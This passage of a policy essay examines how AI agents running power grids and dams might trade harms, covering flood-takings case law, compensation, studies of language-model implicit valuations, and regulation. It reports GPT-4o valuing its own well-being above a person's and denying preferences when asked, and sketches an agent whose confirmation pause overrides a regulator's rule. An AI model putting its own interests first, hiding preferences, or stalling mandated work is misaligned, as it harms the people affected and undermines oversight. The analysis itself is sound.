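The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court explained that this clause stops the government from making a few people alone bear burdens that in fairness the public as a whole should bear. The case concerned suppliers who lost their claims on unfinished boats when the Navy took over the boats, but the principle also applies to a flooded farm.

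For most of the 20th century, the Takings Clause did little for flood victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Flooding and Federal Projects* (2023) describes two main obstacles. The Flood Control Act of 1928 protects the government from liability for flood damage, and a 1939 ruling limited constitutional claims. Takings claims became easier to bring in 2012, when the Supreme Court held in *Arkansas Game & Fish Commission* that even temporary flooding can be a taking. Courts have since ruled that the 1928 act does not block such claims.

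A court dismissed the floodway landowners' suit in 2012 but reinstated it after the Arkansas ruling. In 2017, according to Midpage's *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States*, the court refused to rule for either side without more evidence about each piece of land. The owners had to show that their land flooded more than it would have without the whole Mississippi flood-control system. The government then had to prove that the system's benefits to the owners outweighed the harm.

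The clearest rulings come from Houston, where the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers finished two dams, Addicks and Barker, in the 1940s to protect the city downstream. The Corps considered buying all the land behind the dams that would flood in the storm they were designed for, which was 31.4 inches of rain. It bought only part of that land because it expected to save more in interest than any flood damage would cost, though it recognized that it would one day have to flood the land it hadn't bought. In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey dropped an average of about 31 inches of rain on the area, and the water behind the dams spread into private homes.

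In *Ablan v. US* (2025), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit unanimously held that this was a taking. The government argued that it had acted out of necessity, a defense that covers acts such as destroying a house to stop a city fire. The judges quoted *Armstrong* and rejected the defense because the government had instead chosen which private citizens would get the water.

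Homes downstream flooded too, because the Corps' rules required operators to open the reservoir gates by set amounts once the water passed 101 feet at Addicks or 95.7 feet at Barker and kept rising. Homes downstream could flood at 3,000 cubic feet per second, and the releases reached 13,800. *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs* (2026), a U.S. Court of Federal Claims decision, held that this was also a taking, although the homeowners conceded that the Corps had acted reasonably.

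The written rule counted against the government. Necessity requires an actual emergency and imminent danger, and the judge found that the harm was not unexpected, because the Corps had mapped and scheduled it years before. This trial-court ruling may still change on appeal. If it stands, a public agency that uses an infrastructure agent will rarely be able to claim necessity, since the agent's rule will nearly always exist before the emergency. An agency might therefore be tempted to leave its rules vague, which would be bad for the public because people would lose the chance to challenge a rule before anyone got hurt.

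### Whether the release was worth it

The Corps estimated that a dam failure would put 600,000 lives at risk and cause $21 billion in damage. But it also estimated that the chance of failure was zero if the water at Addicks stayed below 111.6 feet, and less than 1 in a million slightly above that. The water peaked at 109.1 feet. Even a 1 in a million chance of a failure that killed all 600,000 people would mean 0.6 expected deaths, valued at about $8.5 million. The owners of the 12 test properties alone claimed $22 million in damage.

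The arithmetic that makes the release look like a mistake leaves a lot out. Keeping the gates shut would have flooded other homes near Addicks and put deeper water in homes behind the dams. The commanders also had reason to distrust a figure of zero, because both dams were under construction and their submerged outlets were making strange noises. The officers had to decide that night, without the hindsight the judge allowed in deciding whether an emergency had existed. A designer who gives an agent the same failure estimates should ask how much worse those estimates might be when a dam is half-repaired.

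### Is a rule complete without payment?

A rule for choosing whom to harm is incomplete unless it also specifies who pays. The moral reason is in *Armstrong*, and the practical reason is that harm looks free to a decision-maker who doesn't have to pay for it. In its early calculation for Houston, the Corps compared interest with damage as if the same party would pay for both.

The floodway had a similar history. In 1990, the Corps studied buying the land for more than $200 million and leasing it back to farmers, but found that none of the alternatives it studied was economically justified. If a breach causes $300 million in damage once every 80 years, the damage averages less than $4 million a year. Interest on $200 million at 3 percent is $6 million a year, before counting the rent farmers would pay. Leaving the risk with the farmers can therefore cost less overall than buying the land,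 but that doesn't justify refusing to pay them for their losses when a flood comes.

Payment can also distort decisions if the law requires it for only one kind of harm. When the Corps opens its gates, it may owe money to everyone it floods downstream. If it keeps them shut and a dam fails, the 1928 act would probably protect it from most damage suits. The situation is nearly reversed in California, where courts can make utilities pay for fires their lines start even when nobody was careless. But in *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), the state's supreme court blocked a suit over losses from the 2019 shutoffs because the suit would interfere with the commission's regulation. An agent that minimized its owner's legal costs would therefore open the gates too rarely in Houston and cut power too often in California.

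Existing compensation also leaves out much of the harm. The appeals court in *Ablan* disallowed a landlord's lost rent and the cost of housing people displaced from their homes. Compensation is also slow. Farmers on the Missouri River proved in 2018 that the Corps's changes to its operating manual had contributed to flooding that did more than $300 million in damage, but as of July 2026 their case could still go to another trial, according to DTN's *Mo. River Flood Case May Go to Trial* (2026).

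The law also protects only property. When the Corps opened a spillway for 123 days in 2019 to protect New Orleans, oyster farmers lost their stock. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, their case depended on whether they had a property interest the government could take. A ventilator user who faces a 1 in 200 chance of death under option A has lost no property. If the rule doesn't include compensation, she will probably get nothing unless she can prove negligence.

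Compensating the district in option A would cost little. Its 20,000 people make up about 8,000 households, and paying each household $17 for the lost power would cost $136,000, or 3.4 cents for each of the region's 4 million residents. Forty batteries at $2,000 each would add 2 cents per resident. The batteries matter more than the payments because payment comes too late for anyone who dies. The limit on individual risk would still have to apply.

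### The disaster nobody sees

Judging any of these decisions requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. After the 1937 breach, the river at Cairo dropped by 0.4 feet and then rose again. The Corps's engineer calculated that the eventual crest was 3.5 feet lower than it would have been without the breach. Critics thought he was wrong because the river had dropped only 0.4 feet. In 2012, the Corps maintained that the second breach had saved billions of dollars, but that figure also depends on an estimate of the flooding that would have occurred without it.

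A ruling can depend on what the flooding is compared with. In Houston, the government compared it with what would have happened without the dams. The judge compared it with what would have happened if the gates had stayed shut, and the homeowners' expert found that 10 of the 12 test properties would then have stayed dry. The 2017 floodway ruling used a comparison closer to the government's. Neither comparison is simply the correct one, because the no-dams comparison measures whether people gained from the whole system and the shut-gates comparison measures what the particular decision did to them.

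Power shutoffs offer slightly better evidence because crews inspect the lines before turning them back on. After a shutoff in August 2021, PG&E (2021) reported at least 10 cases of damage or hazards, and judged that at least four could have started a fire. Such inspections can test part of the risk estimate. If a utility gives each of 1,000 circuits a 1 in 10 chance of wind damage, crews should find damage on about 100. Crews cannot tell how many sparks would have become fires, or whether any of those fires would have reached a town.

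Investigators can also check whether operators followed their own rule, as the inquiry into Australia's Wivenhoe Dam tried to do. For the floodway, though, they have only two breaches to learn from, 74 years apart, and several floods in which the river stayed below the trigger. A commander who had opened the floodway because of the 1983 forecast would have flooded the farms unnecessarily, but might well have been credited with saving Cairo.

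## Experiments on the tradeoffs AI systems make

Researchers can give an AI system the same choice thousands of times, then change one word and repeat the test. They have done this mostly with language models, which learn their priorities in training rather than following a written formula. Most of the choices involve hotels, waiting rooms and hypothetical rescues, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that run infrastructure.

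### Inferring a price from hotel bookings

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and four extras. The prompt told the model to decide for a user and to answer only A or B. A statistical method called a logit model can estimate the price implied for a feature, such as the view, from the pattern of answers.

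The method gives each option a score, which is a weighted sum of its features. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the model is to choose the higher one:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability of choosing A is 50 percent if the scores are equal and 88 percent if A's score is higher by 2. A computer searches for the weights that best fit the observed choices. Dividing the weight on a feature by the weight on price, and dropping the minus sign, gives how much money the model would trade for that feature.

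Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a weight of 3.09 on a harbor view and −13.25 on price. Reusens and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation, which was about HK$566 for price and 0.5 for the view (scored 0 for city and 1 for harbor). Converted back to the original units, Gemini's weights imply that the harbor view is worth (3.09 / 13.25) × (566 / 0.5), or about HK$264 a night.

The same arithmetic works for a power grid. Suppose an agent's choices imply a weight of −4 on each expected death and −0.02 on each thousand person-hours without power. One death then counts as much as 200,000 person-hours without power. In the winter shortage case, moving from option B to option C adds about 920,000 person-hours without power for each expected death avoided, so this agent would usually stay with B, and the formula puts its chance of choosing C at 13 percent.

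The models put very different prices on hotel features, and those prices changed easily with the prompt. Free cancellation was worth HK$439 to Gemini and HK$1,616 to Llama 3.3 70B, but only HK$122 to human guests in an earlier study. When the prompt described a business traveler whose company was paying, Gemini's price for access to the hotel club rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night. When it described a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time.

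A model arguably should respond to who is paying, but the effect of a longer description is harder to defend. Cutting the description of the club to a bare mention roughly halved the price all three models put on it. Adding gushing detail about the harbor nearly doubled the price of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. An agent that reads reports from each district might likewise favor the district whose engineer writes most eloquently.

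### The price of an hour's wait

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to accept or refuse payments for a user's discomfort. The user would have to wait for an appointment, walk to one, go hungry or take a painful electric shock. The researchers offered amounts from €0.10 to €1,000, fitted a logit curve to the answers, and defined the price as the amount a model accepted half of the time.

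| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Hunger for 60 minutes | Shock at half the user's tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

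The models differed in which harms they ranked as worse, as well as in the amounts they required. GPT-4o required six times as much for the shock as for an hour of hunger, while Claude required eleven times as much for the hunger as for the shock. A utility that switched vendors could therefore unintentionally change how its agent ranks harms.

Differences of this size would matter in the winter shortage. At the US Department of Transportation's value for a statistical life, the 0.13 expected deaths that option C avoids are worth $1.85 million. C leaves people without power for 120,000 person-hours, so it is worthwhile if each person-hour without power costs less than about $15. Claude's price for an hour of waiting is below that figure and its price for an hour of hunger is far above it, but an hour without power is not quite like either.

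Small changes in the prompt also changed the prices. Llama's price for an hour's wait was €0.96 when the prompt was in English and more than €1,000 when it was in Chinese. Mixtral's price was €31.98 if the appointment was with a doctor and €2.10 if it was with a lawyer. Most of the models sometimes turned down money for no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes.

These six models are now old, and some newer ones may be more consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices changed least when Reusens and colleagues reworded their prompts. Models may also do better on familiar choices. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) had GPT-4o rank 13 driving routes with different tolls and travel times, for 768 combinations of traveler and setting. On average, GPT-4o valued travel time about as much as people do, but its valuations varied less with context, especially with the traveler's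 income. This could be an advantage for a utility, since income differences would shift fewer power cuts onto poor districts.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied similar methods to choices about human lives. They showed models two short descriptions of the state of the world, asked which one the model preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed. They then estimated a utility for each outcome with a close relative of the logit model. For lives saved in each country, they fitted a curve of the form

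utility of *N* lives = *a* ln *N* + *b*

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. If two countries have the same *a* of 1 but *b* is 2.3 higher for the second, one life there counts as much as ten in the first. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked outright. GPT-4o also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If a preference like that affected its actions, it would be an awkward trait in an agent deciding whether to disconnect data centers first.

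The logarithmic curve also means that each additional life saved adds less utility. Going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. Saving ten more people adds 0.69*a* if an option already saves ten, but only 0.03*a* if it already saves 300. An agent that really valued lives this way would hardly care whether a regional evacuation saved 300 people or 310, whereas an agent that counted expected deaths would give those ten people the same weight as any other ten.

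Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples, so they mostly avoided the problem that Norcross's trolley driver faced. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to what expected utility theory predicts. But when the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the outcome with the highest estimated utility only a little over 60 percent of the time.

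There is good reason to doubt that GPT-4o would actually trade lives at the 10-to-1 rate. The prompt presents each outcome as an observation and asks which implied state of the world is better. News that a hundred people in a town survived a week without power also implies that the town lost power for a week. A model could rank this news lower for a country where such a failure would be more surprising, without valuing the people there less. The rates also reportedly move much closer to one-to-one when models reason before they answer. Informal repeats on later models still found large gaps between groups, though one model treated the groups nearly alike.

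Other work supports this caution. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested surveys meant to measure a model's cultural values and found that they often lack basic robustness checks. A case study in the paper showed how narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that results vary significantly across models and versions. An exchange rate measured in GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence about any model a utility might buy today.

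### Doing nothing and saying yes

Running reserves thin (option B) can look like doing nothing, while disconnecting a district is plainly an act. A model that prefers inaction would lean toward option B regardless of the numbers. Researchers test for this by switching which option happens if nobody acts.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that favors killing the deer should answer that the driver should ask in the first version and should not object in the second. A model that answers against acting in both versions has chosen opposite outcomes, so its answers show only a preference for inaction.

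Eight models, mostly small or old, did this in 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas. In each of three model families, the larger version did it less. Llama's rate fell from 49 percent with 8 billion parameters to 11 percent with 70 billion. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary decisions, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagreed. The average rate was 30 percent in the selected dilemmas and 12 percent in the ones they left out.

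Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double inaction, but 23 percent of the time it showed the opposite fault and chose to intervene in both versions. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced double inaction, though some answers shifted to double intervention. Asking them to argue against their first answer made double inaction more common.

On a grid, the two versions could be two configurations of the same software. In one, reserves run low unless the agent orders a cut, and in the other, the cut is scheduled and goes ahead unless the agent cancels it. An agent that did nothing would produce option B under the first setup and option A under the second, so the engineer who set the default would have made the choice.

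Newer models have related problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using twenty moral dilemmas. Huang asked whether a model approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed the same action. Suppose a model says it approves of cutting off a district 80 percent of the time, but also says it opposes the cut 60 percent of the time. It supports the cut with probability 0.8 when support means "yes", and with probability 0.4 when support means "no". Huang calculates two numbers from such a pair:

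preference for the cut = 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2

pull of the wording = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

This model slightly favors the cut, but the wording affects its answers more than that preference does.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a pull of 0.91 toward "no", out of a maximum of 1. Changing the order of the options showed that 0.70 of this came from the word itself and 0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the simple test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order and meaning, it had a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. More reasoning reduced this to 0.22.

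Wording matters most when a model is close to undecided. Huang describes this with the same S-shaped curve as in the logit method:

probability of supporting the action = 1 / (1 + e^−((preference ± shift) / width))

The plus sign applies to one wording and the minus sign to the other. If the shift and the width are both 0.2, an undecided model supports the action 73 percent of the time under one wording and 27 percent under the other. With a strong preference of 0.8, the figures are 99 and 95 percent. The choice between options A and B is close on most counts, so a form's wording could determine it.

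Letting models state their decisions in free text is a partial remedy. When Huang did this, 97.5 percent of the answers committed to one course of action, and two other models that classified the answers agreed on 99.3 percent of them. The decisions were also fairly consistent with ratings the models had given on numerical scales. A utility could likewise have its agent write out what it intends to do instead of choosing from a list.

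### A planner with written priorities

Engineers can instead write the priorities down. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner for self-driving cars built this way. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to each road user. It groups the paths by whether they meet its safety conditions, picks the one with the lowest penalty score from the best available group, and repeats the process a moment later.

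Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on physical facts such as mass, speed and the angle of impact. If a 1,500-kilogram car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 47 kilometers an hour and the car's by about 3. The planner ignores age and sex, but it distinguishes people inside vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists. A grid agent could similarly distinguish people who use a ventilator from people who don't, since that concerns how easily someone would be hurt and implies nothing about the worth of their life.

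The cost of the risk on each path is

*J* = *w*_B × average risk + *w*_E × average difference in risk + *w*_M × (greatest harm)^γ − *w*_B × responsibility

The average risk covers everyone nearby. The average difference compares the risks of each pair of road users, so it penalizes unequal risks. The third term depends on the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and γ is a number of at least 1 that reduces this term's influence. The weights *w* set how much each principle counts.

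The responsibility term discounts the risk to people who created the danger, for instance by stepping into the road against the rules. Geisslinger and colleagues intend that endangering such a person should never improve a plan's score. This requires the term to be an average, like the first term, but their formula gives it as a plain sum. With a sum, if one of ten road users gets a 50 percent discount, that person's risk has a weight of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so raising it improves the score. A utility might be tempted to discount the risk to a ventilator user who ignored a warning to charge her battery, but it would be safer to leave the responsibility term out.

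The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it, the planner stays behind them when it can. If no path meets the conditions, the planner ignores speed and comfort and chooses a path based on risk alone. The official limits on individual and societal risk include no such rule for situations in which every option breaks a limit.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They argue that carmakers have an incentive to protect their own passengers first, and report that a planner that does this can leave weaker road users with more of the risk.

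### The planner's formula on a grid

The table applies the formula to the winter shortage, counting a death as a harm of 1 and averaging over the region's 4 million people.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 200 million |
| Average difference, if B's deaths fall evenly | 1 in 10 million | none | 1 in 100 million |
| Average difference, if B's deaths all fall on ventilator users | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 million |
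| Greatest possible harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest individual risk | 1 in 200 | up to 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The formula picks C, or B if rotation is impossible. But two of its terms have much less effect than their names suggest. Every option could kill someone, so the greatest possible harm is the same for all three. The average difference between people's risks can never be more than twice the average risk, because the gap between two people's risks cannot exceed their sum. In a region of 4 million people, a 1 in 200 risk to forty of them adds almost nothing to the average.

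The planner's maximum acceptable risk would protect those forty people much better. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for each decision would rule out option A whenever B or C was available. A grid agent would still need a limit on each person's cumulative risk and a separate limit on disasters.

One objection to such a formula is that somebody has to choose the weights, since no fact about cars or grids determines them. Suppose option B's deaths would be spread evenly across the region. If the agent gives no weight to equality, it switches from B to A once the chance of a blackout passes 1 in 1,500. If equality has the same weight as average risk, the agent switches at 1 in 500, when B has three times as many expected deaths as A. If equality has five times the weight, the agent switches at about 1 in 136, when B has eleven times as many. But if B's deaths would all be among ventilator users, the agent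 switches at about 1 in 1,500 whatever weight equality has.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights adjustable for different cultures and uses, and say more research is needed on how much adjustment is acceptable. They don't settle what the weights should be, but anyone who can see the weights can do the arithmetic above before the software makes any decisions. With a language model, they would have to infer the weights from its answers, and rewording the prompt could change the result.

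### What a fairness limit costs

Grid engineers can also make fairness a constraint that the software has to satisfy while it minimizes cost. In a hypothetical year with 40 shortages like the winter one, each requiring power cuts of 36 minutes in ten of the region's 200 districts, there would be 400 district cuts. Suppose each cut costs customers $30,000 in half of the districts and $45,000 in the other half.

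| Most cuts allowed per district in a year | Cuts in each cheaper district | Cuts in each dearer district | Total cost | Extra cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 0 | $12 million | none |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | $13.5 million | 12.5 percent |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | $15 million | 25 percent |

Without a limit, software that minimizes cost makes every cut in the cheaper districts. A ventilator user there faces a 1 in 5,000 risk of death over the year, twice the British limit for the public, while one in a more expensive district faces none. With a limit of two cuts, every ventilator user faces a risk of 1 in 10,000. If each district has forty ventilator users, expected deaths stay at 0.8, so the extra $3 million distributes the risk more fairly but doesn't reduce it overall.

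Whether that is expensive depends on why some districts are cheaper. If they have fewer factories, the extra cost is a real loss of output. If their residents are merely poorer, income weights would shrink or remove the extra cost.

The form of the constraint also matters. If an engineer requires all districts to have nearly the same number of cuts by the end of the year, software could satisfy the rule by cutting off districts when there is no shortage, just to even up the totals. Unnecessary cuts would not help it satisfy a maximum number of cuts.

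### From a questionnaire to a control room

A model's answers in these experiments don't cut off anyone's power, and a capable model can probably tell from the short, tidy prompts that it is answering a questionnaire. A real agent would work from alarms, forecasts and a long set of instructions, and would see some results of its earlier actions. Huang gave nearly all of the models no standing instructions. An operating manual could easily override the tendencies a model shows without one, since the business-traveler prompt raised one of Gemini's prices a hundredfold.

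Some tests come closer to operations. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez had language models run simulated homes and measured their actions, but only in one home at a time and without a choice between a few people and a whole region. EPRI tests how well leading models answer questions that utilities face, and plans pilots inside utilities to measure accuracy, trust and effects on operations. A model could do well on all of these and still give far too much or too little weight to an hour without heating.

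Results also go out of date quickly. Many of the models tested for prices and exchange rates date from 2024, and a vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing anything the operator sees. Even for a current model, an average over twenty dilemmas is unlikely to reveal a rare mistake. If an agent chose wrongly in 1 percent of shortages, a test with 100 simulated shortages would miss the fault 37 percent of the time.

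## Who should set the rules

A vendor that replaces the model behind an agent can change how a utility weighs deaths against power outages, perhaps without either company noticing. Legislatures, sector regulators, utilities, AI developers, courts or panels of citizens could instead set the rule for that tradeoff deliberately. A good candidate would have the authority to endanger some people for the sake of others, understand both the grid and the software, be accountable for a bad rule, and be able to change it quickly.

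### The candidates

Legislatures have the best claim to authority. Option A endangers forty people without their consent, and people usually expect elected representatives to authorize a burden like that. But legislatures tend to act after disasters. Texas did not require a map of its electricity supply chain until after the 2021 storm. Voting also protects small groups poorly. If one district took every power cut, residents of the other 199 would benefit and could easily outvote it. A legislature therefore has a stronger claim to authority when it sets a general limit than when it approves a list of districts.

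Legislatures often leave the details to regulators. A New York statute, for example, lets the Public Service Commission order industrial users to cut back on natural gas or stop using it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive took its societal risk limit from a judgment that ministers made about Canvey Island and Parliament discussed. Regulators can hire engineers and revise a rule without waiting for a new law, but they depend on the companies they regulate for much of their information.

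Utilities know which switch serves which street, but they bear only part of the harm they cause. California's big utilities broke state guidelines in many of their 2019 power shutoffs. Developers know the most about how a model behaves and can change it quickly. However, no resident chose them, and a developer that supplied a thousand grids would set one policy for all of them.

Courts hear from the people who were harmed, but usually long afterwards. Houston flooded in 2017, and the appeals court did not rule on the homes behind the dams until 2025. A judge can strike down a rule or order compensation, but is poorly placed to design a rotation schedule.

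Panels of citizens can advise on questions of value, where engineers have no special skill. NICE, the English health body, had a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. In 2006, the council considered whether NICE should sometimes favor people in immediate danger of death over patients who were less ill. Most members said yes, in exceptional cases. The council could only advise, and NICE later declined to adopt such a rule, partly because other patients, whom nobody could identify, would lose treatment. The council's question was almost the same as the one that separates option A from option B.

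| | Authority over the public | Knowledge | Answers to | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strong | Little about grids or models | Voters | Slow, except after a disaster |
| Sector regulator | Delegated | Good on grids, less on AI | Legislature and courts | Months to years |
| Utility | Limited | Best on its own wires and customers | Regulator and courts | Days |
| AI developer | None | Best on the model, little on the grid | Mostly its customers | Days |
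| Court | Strong, one case at a time | What the parties can prove | Higher courts | Usually years |
| Citizens' panel | Advisory | What experts explain to it | Whoever convened it | Months |

The bodies with the most authority know the least about the software, which is a reason to divide the work of setting rules among several of them. None of them has yet told an agent how to choose between options like A and B.

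### New York asks for an inventory

New York's regulator has begun by asking utilities what AI they use. On September 17, 2026, the Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into AI at gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) reports that utilities must file twice a year and that the first filings were due within 60 days. Utilities must also state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

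Utility Dive (2026) reports that the order requires "a complete inventory" of AI uses, along with each utility's policies and procedures. The commission will judge these against commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Its broad definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, so even a program that only forecasts demand or ranks repairs belongs in the inventory.

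An inventory doesn't show how a system weighs harms. A utility could truthfully list a machine-learning tool for planning power cuts without mentioning that the tool prices an hour without power at $35 per person. The commission could ask utilities what each system minimizes and with what weights. It could also ask them to report major changes when they happen. Otherwise, if the next filings come in May, a model installed in late November could run the grid all winter before it appeared in a report.

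### Europe's rules for safety components

The European Union's AI Act goes further and classes AI systems as high-risk when they are safety components in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must document these systems, show that they are robust, and monitor them after sale. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the Act permits fully automated operation but requires that people can oversee the system. Where relevant, the system must also have built-in limits that it cannot override. A ceiling on individual risk could be one of those limits, though the Act doesn't set a number.

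None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for infrastructure to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers later copies, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

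Whether an infrastructure agent is a safety component depends partly on how its developer describes it. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. The European Union's explanatory text excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or better performance. A vendor might therefore call its load-shedding software a cost optimizer. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the second half of the definition depends on the consequences of a failure, whatever the developer intended. Software that could black out a region by mistake would seem to qualify.

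The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026. They are not binding, and the Commission set no timetable for adopting them. McCann FitzGerald, an Irish law firm, reports that the draft covers an infrastructure system only if its operator is a "critical entity", one of the organizations that governments had to designate by July 2026. The same dispatch agent could then be high-risk at a national grid company and unregulated at a small town's utility, even though a mistake at either would put a ventilator user in the same danger.

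The draft also requires a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. An agent that carries out option A protects the grid, so it probably meets this test. But the test covers only the safety of the infrastructure, not the safety of the forty people the agent puts at risk.

In examples from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, software that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk, but software that forecasts demand, warns operators of a coming outage or predicts grid imbalances is not. The Service Desk concedes that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, but sees no direct link to harm. By this reasoning, a program that gave operators an estimate of the chance of a blackout in option B would probably not count as high-risk, even though changing the estimate from 1 in 2,000 to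 1 in 1,000 would reverse the ranking of A and B by expected deaths.

Other parts of the draft are stricter. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, a German law firm, it treats several AI components as one system if together they materially influence a decision, so a forecast that feeds an agent might count as high-risk after all. A system can still be high-risk even if a person approves each action. A general-purpose language model can also be high-risk if the developer's manuals and advertising don't consistently rule out high-risk uses.

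The United States has no comparable federal rule. Guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 advises against letting large language models make safety decisions in industrial control, but a utility would not break the law by ignoring it.

### What developers tell their models

Without an official rule, an agent built on a language model relies partly on what its developer taught it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists factors they should consider, including how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and whether it would fall only on people who had consented to it.

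These factors describe the winter shortage fairly well. Any death would be irreversible under either option, and nobody has consented to either. Option B threatens many more people than option A, but its disaster is much less likely. The constitution doesn't give the factors numerical weights, so two models could follow it faithfully and choose differently. Anthropic deliberately relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. It also wrote this list mainly to help a model decide whether to assist with a request, which is a different task from dividing a shortage between two groups of strangers.

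The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few things, including helping to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. A grid operator that cuts off a district to save the grid is presumably not attacking it. Anthropic notes that a model can always obey all the prohibitions by refusing to act, but warns that refusing is not automatically safe. This warning is especially relevant to a grid, because an agent that refuses to disconnect anyone has chosen option B.

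The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the company that builds a product on the model, and that company's instructions above the user's. It tells models acting as agents to limit side effects and favor steps they can undo. This advice helps less than it appears to, because an agent can restore power to a district in minutes but cannot reverse a death. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies are more direct and prohibit automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review.

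### When a default conflicts with a rule

Neither company's document gives regulators their own place in the order of authority. A regulator's rule reaches the model either through the utility's instructions or through whatever information the model has about the law. The Model Spec tells models not to break the law, so a binding rule should prevail over a utility's contrary instruction. The outcome is less clear if a regulator's rule conflicts with one of the developer's own principles.

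Suppose rotation is impossible and a regulator has ruled that utilities must choose option A whenever the chance of a regional blackout exceeds 1 in 1,500. The forecast goes above that level, and the utility tells its agent to disconnect the district. The agent sees forty names on the medical register and, following its developer's default, pauses to ask for confirmation. Nobody answers, reserves run down, and the region ends up with option B. The default has overridden the regulator's rule, although the developer may never have thought about power cuts.

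The utility would probably have to answer for the result, even though it could not have known how the model would behave. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation assumes a company can foresee and control the risks of its own work, and that this assumption fails for agentic AI because the company sets the goal but the software chooses the means. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and customers often don't know the weaknesses. An agent bought from outside may also have a very different tolerance for risk from its user's, and the user can't easily detect or correct the difference. Any utility that buys an agent therefore faces, in practice, Thoma's question about whose caution a machine should copy.

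Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated company primarily responsible but extend regulation to developers and others in the supply chain, according to what each knows and can control. Microsoft helped fund their research, but an AI supplier would not normally favor a proposal to regulate suppliers more.

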